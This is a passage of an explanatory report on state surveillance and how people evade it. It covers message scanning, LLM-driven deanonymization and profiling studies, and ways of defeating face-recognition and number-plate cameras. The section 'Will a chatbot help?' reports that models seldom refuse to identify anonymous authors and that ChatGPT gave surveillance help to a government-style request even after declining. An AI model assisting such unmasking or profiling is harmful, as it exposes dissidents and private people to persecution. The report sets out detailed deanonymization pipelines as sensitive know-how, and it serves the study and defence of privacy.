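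The best-known reply is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen security researchers including Anderson, Blaze, Diffie and Schneier. It argues that scanning every phone is bulk interception carried out on everybody's devices. The software can look for anything once somebody changes the list of targets, and users can't check the list because it is secret. The software also gives hackers a new target, while criminals can alter pictures until the fingerprints no longer match. Apple had announced such a system for iPhones two months before the paper. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had made unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against the current proposals, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Breyer, a campaigner and former member of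 the European Parliament.

Cheap inference makes it affordable to scan messages for grooming. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried 100 billion messages a day. At 20 tokens a message and ten cents per million tokens, running a small model on all of them would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year, and less if users' phones did the work. False alarms would be a bigger problem than cost. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a million, police or moderators would receive 100,000 innocent messages a day, many of them from private conversations between teenagers or within families.

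### Assistants that read the screen

AI assistants collect the same information without any order, because people choose to use them. An assistant that summarises a user's messages needs access to the decrypted text. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds so that the user can search them later. In the test version, other programs could read the database of screenshots. After an outcry, Microsoft encrypted the database, made Recall optional and released it in 2025. Signal's developers changed their Windows app to block screenshots by default, but they can't stop the other person in a chat from using a program that reads the screen another way.

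Companies that run cloud assistants usually store conversations in a form they can read. In 2025 a New York court hearing a newspaper's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months. The same year *Forbes* reported what appeared to be the first known American warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A state that obtains such chats doesn't need to pay for a model to draw out a person's thoughts, because the person has already typed them to an assistant.

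Some companies run AI models on servers designed so that the company can't read users' data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and WhatsApp followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which can summarise encrypted chats. The server decrypts the data only while the model is working, then discards them. Before sending anything, the phone checks cryptographic proof that the server is running software that outside researchers can inspect. A government could still order the company to change that software, but the change would be hard to keep secret.

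The protection also depends on the hardware. In 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD chips built for this kind of sealed computing, although they needed physical access to the machine. A company or state agency inside a data centre could have that access. Apple uses its own chips, which the researchers didn't attack.

An open-weight model running on one's own computer sends nothing to a server, so an eavesdropper has no packets to measure. Models small enough for a laptop or a phone are weaker, but they can summarise a conversation or translate an article. The assistant's history stays on the device, so users have to protect that instead. If police unlock a seized phone, as they seem to have done with Mwangi's in Kenya, they can read that history too.

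## Can people still be anonymous in what they write online?

Phone searches and orders to companies work when the state knows whom it is after. When a critic writes in public under an invented name, the state can read every word but doesn't know who she is. If the platform has her phone number and obeys the government, the police can ask for it. If the platform is abroad or refuses, they have to work out who she is from what she has written. A skilled investigator could sometimes do this, but it took hours or days per account, and the time required protected nearly everyone else.

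Researchers knew long before language models that harmless details could identify people. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released as anonymous to public profiles on the film site IMDb. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. AI agents have since repeated the Netflix attack with less effort and better results. When given the fewest ratings, they identified 79% of people, compared with 56% for the 2008 method, according to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026).

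### From a profile to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, a group based at ETH Zurich, combined the two steps of inferring traits and matching them to a person. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, where people use their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and anything else that led straight to the person. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web, and either named somebody or gave no name.

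The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent did worse on two small groups from Reddit, finding 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong name. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs in general terms, so the agent had little to search for.

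An agent that searches the open web gives one result, and nobody can tell how much of it the search engine deserves credit for. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system for a closed test, in which it had to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. The system works in four stages:

- Extract: a language model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short profile of its owner.
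- Search: a program converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
- Reason: a cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model compares that one closely with the LinkedIn profile.
- Calibrate: the stronger model gives its confidence in the match, and the attacker drops every match below a chosen level.

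Requiring more confidence before naming someone makes the names more reliable but produces fewer of them. For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix method to score each pair of profiles on 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, giving more weight to rare ones.

| Method | Share of people found when 90% of names are right | Share found when 99% are right |
|---|---|---|
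| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision came from the model's reasoning about a shortlist, work an investigator used to do. The system's performance also declined fairly slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extending that trend gives 45% among a million, though nobody has tested it at that size.

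### Where the test accounts came from

Researchers can check whether an attack has identified someone only if they already know who the person is, so Lermen and colleagues used people who had identified themselves. Such people had little reason to hold back other details. The researchers' cleaning rules removed evidence of identity such as a personal website, but kept employers, universities, the names of colleagues and even a local café. A dissident who feared arrest would avoid mentioning most of these, so 67% probably overstates how often the agent would identify her.

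Lermen and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more rashly about them. That seems reasonable for accounts that say little, but less convincing for accounts whose owners aren't among the candidates, where every guess is wrong.

Interviews that Anthropic published with identifying details removed offer a more realistic test. The company had asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. By the researchers' own judgement, it identified nine and named two people who didn't fit. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a smaller model on all 1,250 interviews and could confirm only 43 matches, or 3.4%. A scientist who describes a project has often published a paper about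 it that a search engine can find, whereas most people's work leaves no such trace.

### One comment can be enough

Some writers can be identified even if they reveal nothing about themselves. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of suspects. The texts included about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised them and must have recognised the reviewers from other things they had written.

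The same model matched 31% of recent Reddit comments to the username behind them. It matched 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% for people with up to 50 posts, and 2% for people with none. A username isn't a real name, but if a regular poster opens a second account for riskier opinions, a single comment may be enough to link it to her first.

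The models' confidence scores were also a good guide to whether their answers were right. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. The people most exposed are those who have published a lot under their own names, such as journalists, academics and campaigners, and also want to write something unsigned. Someone who has written very little online is still hard to recognise this way, though agents that search the web may identify them by other means.

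### From a name to a file

Once an agency has identified someone, it wants to know about her life. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that compiles a file on a named person using only publicly searchable online sources. It matched professional investigators on questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the costs as $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

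The agent also wrote full files on about 140 volunteers, at about $100 each, and 89 of them read theirs. On average, they rated the files 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile one, which would cost $1,500 at an FBI agent's rate of $50 an hour. One volunteer's file contained evidence of an affair that he had thought was well hidden, which the agent found by lining up the dates of two relationships. Another's contained his home address, which the agent had worked out from the letters and number in his family's email domain. Of the 89, 27% thought their file could seriously harm them or people close to them.

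The imaginary security service from an earlier section would pay up to $200 a year to watch someone who goes to protests. At $100 a file, it could justify compiling one on each of the country's 500,000 protesters, for a total of $50 million. Location records can also identify people. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) simulated the movement data that brokers sell and had AI agents try to name the people in it. The agents succeeded in 72% of the cases where a unique answer existed, at $2.24 an attempt.

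### When most accounts have no match

In the tests of both the agent and the four-stage system, every account had a right answer waiting to be found. A police force that compares a million anonymous accounts with its list of known activists is in a different position, because most of the accounts belong to people who aren't on the list. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens to precision:

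Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is on the list. Of those accounts, the system names a share T correctly and a share M incorrectly. F is the share of the remaining accounts to which it gives any name.

Suppose T is 54% and M is 6%, which gives 90% precision when everyone has a match, as in the LinkedIn test. Suppose F is also 6%. The table shows what happens in a search of 10,000 accounts.

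| Accounts whose owner is on the list | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,400 | 600 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 2,700 | 600 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 540 | 600 | 47% |
| 100 | 54 | 600 | 8% |
| 10 | 5 | 600 | 1% |

The system makes the same number of mistakes in each row but gives fewer and fewer correct names, so a growing share of its answers are wrong. An officer who has read that the system is "90% accurate" would greatly overestimate how reliable the names in the last few rows are.

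The attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, 90% of the names given by a version of their system could still be correct, though it would find only about 9% of the people with a match. In a search of ten million accounts, that means about 90 correct names and 10 wrong ones. To make so few mistakes, the system would have to wrongly name someone for no more than about one unmatched account in a million, but the test contained only 5,000 unmatched accounts. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of showing no mistakes, and the real search would wrongly name about 2,000 people.

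The same problem arises when the state looks for a kind of person instead of an author. The imaginary country has ten million adults and, by the odds given earlier, about 35 plotters. Suppose a model reads everyone's posts and flags 90% of the plotters and one in 1,000 other people. It would flag about 30 plotters and 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 300 of those flagged would be a plotter.

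Opponents of mass screening have long used this argument, and it was strong when an officer had to check each flag. Cheap second checks weaken it. It would cost $40,000 to have an agent look into all 10,000 flagged people at $4 each. If the agent cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the plotters, the service would have 100 innocent people and 28 plotters left, few enough to visit. Filtering has worked in tests. When Wen and Li kept only the names that models had marked as high-confidence, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest setups.

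But this assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. A model that mistook a song lyric for a threat may do so again, and a stronger model may agree with it if nothing else the person has written makes the meaning clear. If half of the false flags remained after every check, 5,000 innocent people would still be flagged.

A state may also not care that its list is mostly wrong. Such a list can still help a government that, like Iran's, sends warnings to keep people at home. The base-rate problem protects people much better where the police must convince a judge before they act.

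### Will a chatbot help?

The companies that run the best models could make them refuse to name authors, but at present they seldom do. The models that Desai and colleagues tested refused fewer than 2% of such requests through the interface that programmers use. Refusal is technically possible, because Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the ordinary interface.

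*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) found that models typically refused only explicit requests to unmask an author. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block attacks like theirs, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded requests, covering camera networks, profiles of individuals, monitoring software and automated tracking of activists. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. It helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of the seven about physical infrastructure, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring schemes. In one reply it declined to help suppress dissidents, then described how a government could combine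 cameras, phone records and social media to find a protest's organisers.

The 60% figure describes this set of requests and isn't an estimate of a general rate. The study wasn't designed to sample what people ask, one person judged the answers, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which model the public site was running. Much of the advice was probably already available in manuals and forums. It would help a small police force or a private stalker more than a national agency, whose engineers can themselves work out where to put cameras.

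Providers can also watch for misuse. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for human rights protests. An agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most accurate of the 15 setups that Wen and Li tested on made-up interviews about real people, all of them with web search. The five scored within about one percentage point of each other, so an agency would lose very little accuracy by not using American companies' models.

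### Writing less, and under more names

The simplest countermeasure is to reveal less. Lermen and colleagues measured its effect with Reddit users who had discussed films in both the main film forum and smaller ones. They treated each person's comments in the two places as separate accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, 8% of those with two to four, 23% of those with five to nine and 48% of those with ten or more.

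People can also try to stay anonymous by keeping separate accounts for separate purposes. This seems to help if the accounts have almost nothing in common. In one test, nearly half of the people had only one film in common between their accounts, and the system rarely found them. Using a fresh account for the same kind of conversation helps much less. Lermen and colleagues divided the comments of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them, and hid the later halves among 5,000 other accounts. The system still matched a third of them, with 99% of its matches correct.

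Everyone in that test had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, and none of them was trying to seem like a different person. Someone who deliberately changed her subjects and habits might be harder to identify, but she would have to do so in every comment, because an attacker needs only a few slips. A dissident who never mentions her city, her job or her friends also has a harder time persuading anyone that she knows what she is talking about.

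### Letting a model rewrite the text

People are poor judges of which details reveal who they are. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users estimate what a model can infer from their text, concluded that privacy can't depend on users' vigilance. A language model can edit a short post for them for well under a cent, and it might also remove stylistic habits they don't notice.

Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author harder to recognise without changing the meaning. On a set of private peer reviews, the share that Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. The share that Opus 5.5 could attribute fell only from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from 35% to 31% on research papers, because a paper's subject and argument point to its authors whatever the wording. Rewriting did little to hide famous writers. Opus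 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, and still identified who wrote 27 or 28 of them after rewriting.

Wen and Li compared several defences against agents that can search the web. Each interview drew on a real person's public pages. The table covers 143 interviews in which at least one setup had identified the person, so accuracy in the first row is higher than it would be for a random sample. Accuracy is averaged over 12 setups.

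| What was done to the interview | Share of characters changed | Interviews that the models attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75% |
| Software masked the names | 0.4% | 62% |
| Masked names, then AI paraphrase | 1.5% | 46% |
| A trained model cut out the identifying phrases | 2.6% | 35% |
| False details replaced some true ones | 0.9% | 34% |

Organisations usually mask names before they publish interviews, but this did little to keep people anonymous. At least one setup still identified 85% of them. A job described in ordinary words, together with a project and the years it lasted, can identify someone as well as their name would.

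False details worked best, preventing every setup from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. But several of the reasoning models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named their original suspect. An agency that knew how a popular rewriting tool worked could also prepare its own model to identify people despite the changes.

A writer can use the attacker's methods to check her own draft. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* proposes running an attack on the draft, reading the model's reasons for naming someone, and rewriting the passages it relied on. Using an open-weight model on her own computer keeps the draft private, but that model may miss clues that a stronger one would pick up. The only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tried on the conference reviews attributed 5% of them, against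 55% for Fable 5.2, so its failure to identify a writer would be weak evidence that a stronger model would also fail.

### Adding noise

False details are a form of obfuscation, which means adding misleading data to make the true data harder to use. Two browser extensions made it well known. TrackMeNot, which Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in 2006, sends invented queries to search engines to make the user's real ones harder to pick out. AdNauseam, which Howe and Nissenbaum later built with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv, hides the advertisements on a page and clicks on all of them in the background, so that the clicks reveal nothing about the user's interests. Google removed AdNauseam from Chrome's extension store in 2017.

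Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defended obfuscation in their book *Obfuscation* (2015). They see it as a tool for people who can't avoid being watched, can't check what happens to their data and have no power to change the rules. Critics object that it is dishonest, wastes other people's resources and spoils data that might be useful. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that this depends on what the data are for and who has the power. If a company takes someone's data without giving her a real choice, they argue, she owes it less candour than she would owe an equal. They don't claim that noise defeats a determined opponent, and often it only delays one.

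TrackMeNot's invented searches were fairly easy to filter out even before language models. In 2010 the computer scientists Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena trained simple programs on a user's past searches, and these picked out about half of the real queries while hardly ever mistaking an invented one for real. Cheap language models make the sorting easier still. If a woman hides 1,000 posts of 50 tokens each among 10,000 invented ones of the same length, an agency paying ten cents per million tokens can read them all for about 5.5 cents, instead of half a cent for the real posts alone. The invented posts add so little to the cost that they have to mislead the model to protect her.

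Models also write far better noise than TrackMeNot could, including noise in the style of a particular person. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users it knew well and could recognise from their real comments. For 45% of these users, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the person imitated. Once such fakes are common, a text in somebody's style is weaker evidence that she wrote it, which helps an author who needs to deny it. The fakes also help anyone who wants to get her into trouble.

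Changing details to hide someone's identity can also hurt strangers. When Wen and Li's agents saw the right name in their search results but still answered wrongly, they named another specific person 82% of the time. A dissident who changes her home town and profession in an anonymous interview may be describing a real person, and the police may visit him instead.

### Posts that already exist

These methods protect only what a person writes from now on. She can't control copies of her old posts. Lermen and colleagues took their Reddit comments from collections that anyone can download, and deleting a comment from Reddit doesn't delete it from those collections. Desai and colleagues point out that it also doesn't remove what a model learned from the comment during training. Encrypted messages that a state recorded years ago can stay safe if the sender used a long enough key, but public posts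 are unencrypted, so every later model can search them for clues to who wrote them.

Later models recognise more online writers. Opus 5.5 recognised who wrote 17% of a set of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, did so for 31% of the same comments. More computing per question also raises the success rate. For accounts that Fable 5.2 had only slight knowledge of, it rose from 8% at the lowest level of effort to 38% at the highest.

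## Can people hide their faces and cars from cameras?

People have tried to avoid facial recognition by wearing make-up, printed glasses or masks, and by altering their photos with software before posting them. Methods that only confuse the recognition software have tended to fail when it improved. Covering the face works better, but some governments have responded with laws against it.

### From a camera frame to a name

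A face recognition system first uses a detector to find the faces in an image. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Lermen and colleagues' system made from written profiles. A face embedding often has 512 numbers, and two photos of the same person should give similar embeddings. The system compares each new embedding with a gallery of embeddings made from photos of known people, and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

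Searching a police database for a matching face costs almost nothing. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Comparing one face with all of them takes about 8.4 billion multiplications, which a single graphics chip can do in well under a second. Police mostly run such searches after a crime, using a picture from a security camera, a phone or social media. This is called retrospective face recognition. Live face recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist of wanted people.

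A person can interfere at four points:

| Step | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| The camera takes a picture | Cover the face or keep out of view |
| The detector looks for a face | Break up the patterns it relies on |
| The network turns the face into numbers | Wear something that changes the numbers |
| The system searches the gallery | Spoil the photos the gallery was made from |

### Make-up and printed glasses

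In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey, then a student in New York, designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up meant to stop software from detecting a face. He named it after the patterns painted on warships in the First World War. The usual detector at the time, Viola-Jones, looked for simple arrangements of light and dark, such as a nose bridge lighter than the eyes on either side. Harvey hid these under lopsided fringes and blocks of colour, so the detector found no face. Within a few years, Viola-Jones was replaced by neural-network detectors, which learn from many thousands of varied examples. Harvey has since warned that he made the designs for the older software.

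For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames, at about 22 cents a pair, after using a computer to adjust the colours until a particular face-recognition network gave wrong answers. Three of the researchers wore the glasses, and the network failed to recognise them in at least 80% of video images. It misidentified one, a 41-year-old man, as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images. But the researchers had full access to the network, which was trained to recognise at most 143 people, and they sat indoors in even light. Protesters can't inspect the police's network or control the light outdoors.

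In a more realistic test in 2021, Nitzan Guetta and colleagues used software to choose where to put ordinary-looking make-up on 20 volunteers, who then walked along a corridor past two cameras. The face-recognition system recognised them in 1.2% of frames, compared with 48% when they wore no make-up and 34% when the make-up was applied at random. But a police camera takes many frames, and one good frame may be enough. If the chance of recognition were independent in each frame, the system would have a 70% chance of recognising a wearer at least once in 100 frames. Successive frames look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but the wearer would also pass more than one camera, which would raise it.

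### Masks

A mask hides part of the face instead of misleading the network. In July 2020 NIST, the American standards agency, published test results for 89 face recognition programs developed before the pandemic. It had drawn masks digitally on photos of about a million people and tested whether each program could tell if two photos showed the same person. The best programs failed to recognise about 5% of masked people, compared with 0.3% without masks. Many otherwise good programs failed on 20% to 50%.

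By the end of that year developers had submitted 65 new programs. On masked faces, some made a tenth as many mistakes as the same companies' earlier programs, and the best failed between 2.4% and 5% of the time. The companies had achieved this by training their networks to rely more on the eyes and brow.

These tests used posed photos or pictures taken at border desks, and compared each with only one other. A lamppost camera films moving people from above, and its software compares each face with a long list, so a mask probably protects better there than NIST's figures suggest. NIST also found more errors when the mask covered more of the nose. Adding sunglasses and a low hat leaves the network almost nothing to measure, and later versions of the software cannot recover features the camera did not record.

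### Altering photos before posting them

Most people don't want to wear a mask and sunglasses in public. They can instead alter the photos they post online, which companies such as Clearview AI copy to build the galleries they match faces against. In July 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that changes a photo's pixels slightly, so that it looks the same to people but a face-recognition network converts it into the wrong numbers. If a company copies only altered photos of a user, its gallery holds a false description of that user's face, and a clear picture from a street camera shouldn't match it. People downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times in its first nine months. LowKey, a similar tool that runs on a website, followed in January 2021.

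In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested both tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They altered all of one celebrity's photos in the gallery, tried to recognise that person in unaltered photos, and averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The tools worked well against an older network, which gave the wrong name for 8% of photos of unprotected people and 55% to 77% of photos of protected ones.

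Companies can easily study photo-altering tools and learn to defeat them, because the tools have to be public for ordinary people to use. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photos of half the celebrities and trained the network to treat the altered and original versions as the same person. The network then recognised people who used the tools at least as accurately as everyone else. They also trained a detector that spotted altered photos with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall. A company could use it to discard those photos, and police could use it to list the people who were trying to hide.

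A company can also defeat photo-altering tools such as Fawkes and LowKey by waiting for newer networks. The first version of Fawkes fooled only the network it was designed against. An updated version in April 2021 fooled several, one of them every time, but failed against MagFace, a network published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a network that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. Neither MagFace nor CLIP had been designed to resist these tools.

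Switching to the better version of Fawkes didn't protect people who had used the old one. The new version fooled one network when used alone. But when half of a person's photos carried the old alteration and half the new one, that network was wrong only 6% of the time, because the old photos were enough to identify the person.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race between altered photos and face recognition, because a user can't change a photo in response to a new network once somebody has copied it. Her alteration has to fool every network that anyone builds for as long as she looks roughly the same, while the company needs only one network that can recognise her despite it. A network trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can still recognise the same person at 30. Even a perfect tool would come too late for most adults, because a company could build its gallery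 from photos posted before 2020, and a single unaltered picture greatly weakens the protection.

The test used tidy, labelled photos, which helps the company. But a match counted as a failure unless the right name came first, whereas a detective might be happy with a list of 50 names. The argument about who moves first doesn't depend on either choice.

People cannot run Fawkes on the passport, driving-licence and custody photos that a state took itself, which limits how well the tool protects them from police.

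### Newer attempts

Researchers have kept designing such tools. In some schemes, such as *FoggySight* (2020), users alter photos to protect one another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that this can't help people whose unaltered photos are already online. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists many more tools, including programs that add make-up to a face in a photo or change its expression, and T-shirts printed to defeat face detectors.

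*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) agrees that small changes to pixels can't protect faces reliably, and proposes generating a new picture of the face that people would still recognise. Because the new picture doesn't contain the original face, a later network may have less to recover, but any feature that lets friends recognise the person might eventually let software do so too.

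*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes FaceCloak, a more convenient way to protect photos with small changes. FaceCloak takes one photo of a person, generates a few varied synthetic ones, and learns a single pattern that she can add to any picture of herself. It did better than 29 earlier methods against ten recognition networks. The tests used only networks that already existed, so they don't show whether it would work against later ones. Reusing one pattern may create another weakness, since anyone with the original and altered copies of one photo could estimate the pattern and try subtracting it from her other altered photos.

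### Who pays for each round

A disguise worn in the street has an advantage over an altered photo. The police have to choose their software first, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say favours the wearer, because she can then design a disguise that beats it. In practice, she seldom knows which software the police use, and she may not find out that her disguise has failed until she is arrested.

The advantage also ends when the police keep the recording. A cropped picture of a face takes about ten kilobytes, so a hundred sightings of one person every day for a year would fill 365 megabytes, which costs under a cent to store. As with altered photos, a better network can later recognise a face that fooled this year's, unless the face was covered.

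Protesters also have to buy a disguise for each person, while a software company pays for a fix only once. Suppose the half a million protesters in the imaginary country each spend $10 on patterned glasses, $5 million in all, and a software company spends $500,000 on training its network to ignore the pattern. Every police force that uses the software gets the fix in an update, and the protesters have to buy new glasses. These invented sums probably understate the protesters' burden, because they leave out the time and trouble of wearing the glasses. The real fixes were cheap. A handful of academics broke Fawkes and LowKey, and the companies in NIST's tests adapted to masks within months.

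By contrast, one encryption update protected all of WhatsApp's users and left agencies to target phones one by one. A phone maker could similarly alter every photo by default, which would spare users the effort and stop them standing out. But each photo's protection would still be fixed on the day it was posted.

### What a covered face leaves in view

A disguise can attract the attention it was meant to avoid. In January 2019 a man in Romford, east London, pulled his jumper up over his chin as he walked past a police trial of live face recognition. Officers stopped and photographed him anyway, and fined him £90 after he swore at them. Masks didn't attract this kind of attention in 2020, when most people wore one. Like an anonymity network, masks protect each user better when many people use them.

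Software can also track people without seeing their faces. Watrix, a Chinese company, claimed in 2018 that it could identify people by their walk from 50 metres away with 94% accuracy, even when they had their backs to the camera. Clothes and bags can be enough to pick somebody out of a crowd, as police did with the students in Delhi. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* describes a privately run network of over 5,000 cameras in New Orleans that, according to a privacy group, can track clothing, cars and bicycles as well as faces. If one camera records the person without a mask, the police can then identify them in footage from the whole route.

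Phones reveal their owners' location whatever they wear, as Iran's protesters found. Many protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 understood this and paid cash for single train tickets instead of using their travel cards, which record journeys. They also wore black, carried umbrellas and shone laser pointers at cameras. They had to take all these precautions together each time they protested.

### Banning the disguise

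Hong Kong's government then used a 1922 emergency law to ban face coverings at protests from 5 October 2019. Offenders faced up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. Thousands of people marched in masks anyway. A court struck the ban down in November, but the city's highest court upheld it in December 2020, while the government was requiring everyone to wear masks against the coronavirus.

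A state can ban face coverings without doing any research. It can't arrest everyone in a large masked crowd, so a ban works mainly by frightening people who were undecided and by giving officers a reason to stop anyone they choose. A ban also works against every kind of covering, including those that no software could see through.

Democracies have such laws too. Several American states banned masks in public in the 1940s and 1950s to expose members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some have since used those laws against other protesters. British police can order people in a designated area to take off face coverings, and the government introduced a bill in 2025 to make hiding one's identity at certain protests an offence. Mask bans expose people who attack others from behind a mask, but also people who would lose their jobs if an employer saw them at a march.

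### Cars

Cars are harder to hide than faces, because the law requires drivers to display a plate designed to be read. Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, find the plate and turn it into text, which is much easier than recognising a face. According to *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026), police can also search Flock's camera network for a car by its bumper stickers and dents, so covering the plate isn't enough to hide the car.

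*Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that Americans have tried everything from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns to hide from cameras. Security researcher Bill Swearingen designs some of these patterns for clothes and car wraps, according to *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026). Like CV Dazzle, they are meant to interfere with the detection software.

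Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a test on a Toyota Yaris. The camera detected the plain car as a vehicle with over 90% confidence, and Swearingen said that it wouldn't save a photo if its confidence fell below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped in the pattern, apparently because it also uses the wheels and the heat the car gives off. It failed to trigger only when the testers covered the side windows as well. The driver could then hardly see out, and any officer could easily have spotted the car. Flock could presumably defeat this too by lowering the threshold or training its detector on pictures of wrapped cars.

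Small licence plate stickers are cheaper and less obvious. Benn Jordan, a musician who makes videos about surveillance, designed some that confuse the software but leave the plate legible to people. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warned that using them could mean jail in Florida. A state law that took effect in October 2025 makes it a crime to alter a plate with anything that interferes with reading or recording it, punishable by up to 60 days in jail. Buying or owning a device made for this purpose is also a crime, and selling one carries a heavier penalty. The legislators had toll dodgers and criminals in mind as well as people who object to Flock, but the law gives the state an inexpensive way to counter the stickers.

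### Where police scan faces now

Live face recognition can spread quickly once the software is good enough, as it has in Britain. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) cites a consultancy's count of 13.3 million faces scanned by British police between 2015 and September 2025, 10.3 million of them in the last two years of that period. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it. London's Metropolitan Police scanned over 470,000 people and made 173 arrests in a six-month trial of cameras on lampposts in Croydon, and plans to put cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Officers elsewhere can scan a face with a phone. Merseyside's force tried this on 125 phones in one area, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use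 of facial recognition apps*.

The money goes on staff and equipment. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the police who patrol London's railways spent £320,000 on scanning more than 500,000 faces, or about 64 pence each, and that the system did not lead directly to any arrests. Falling computing costs won't change that sum much, because officers still have to stand near the cameras.

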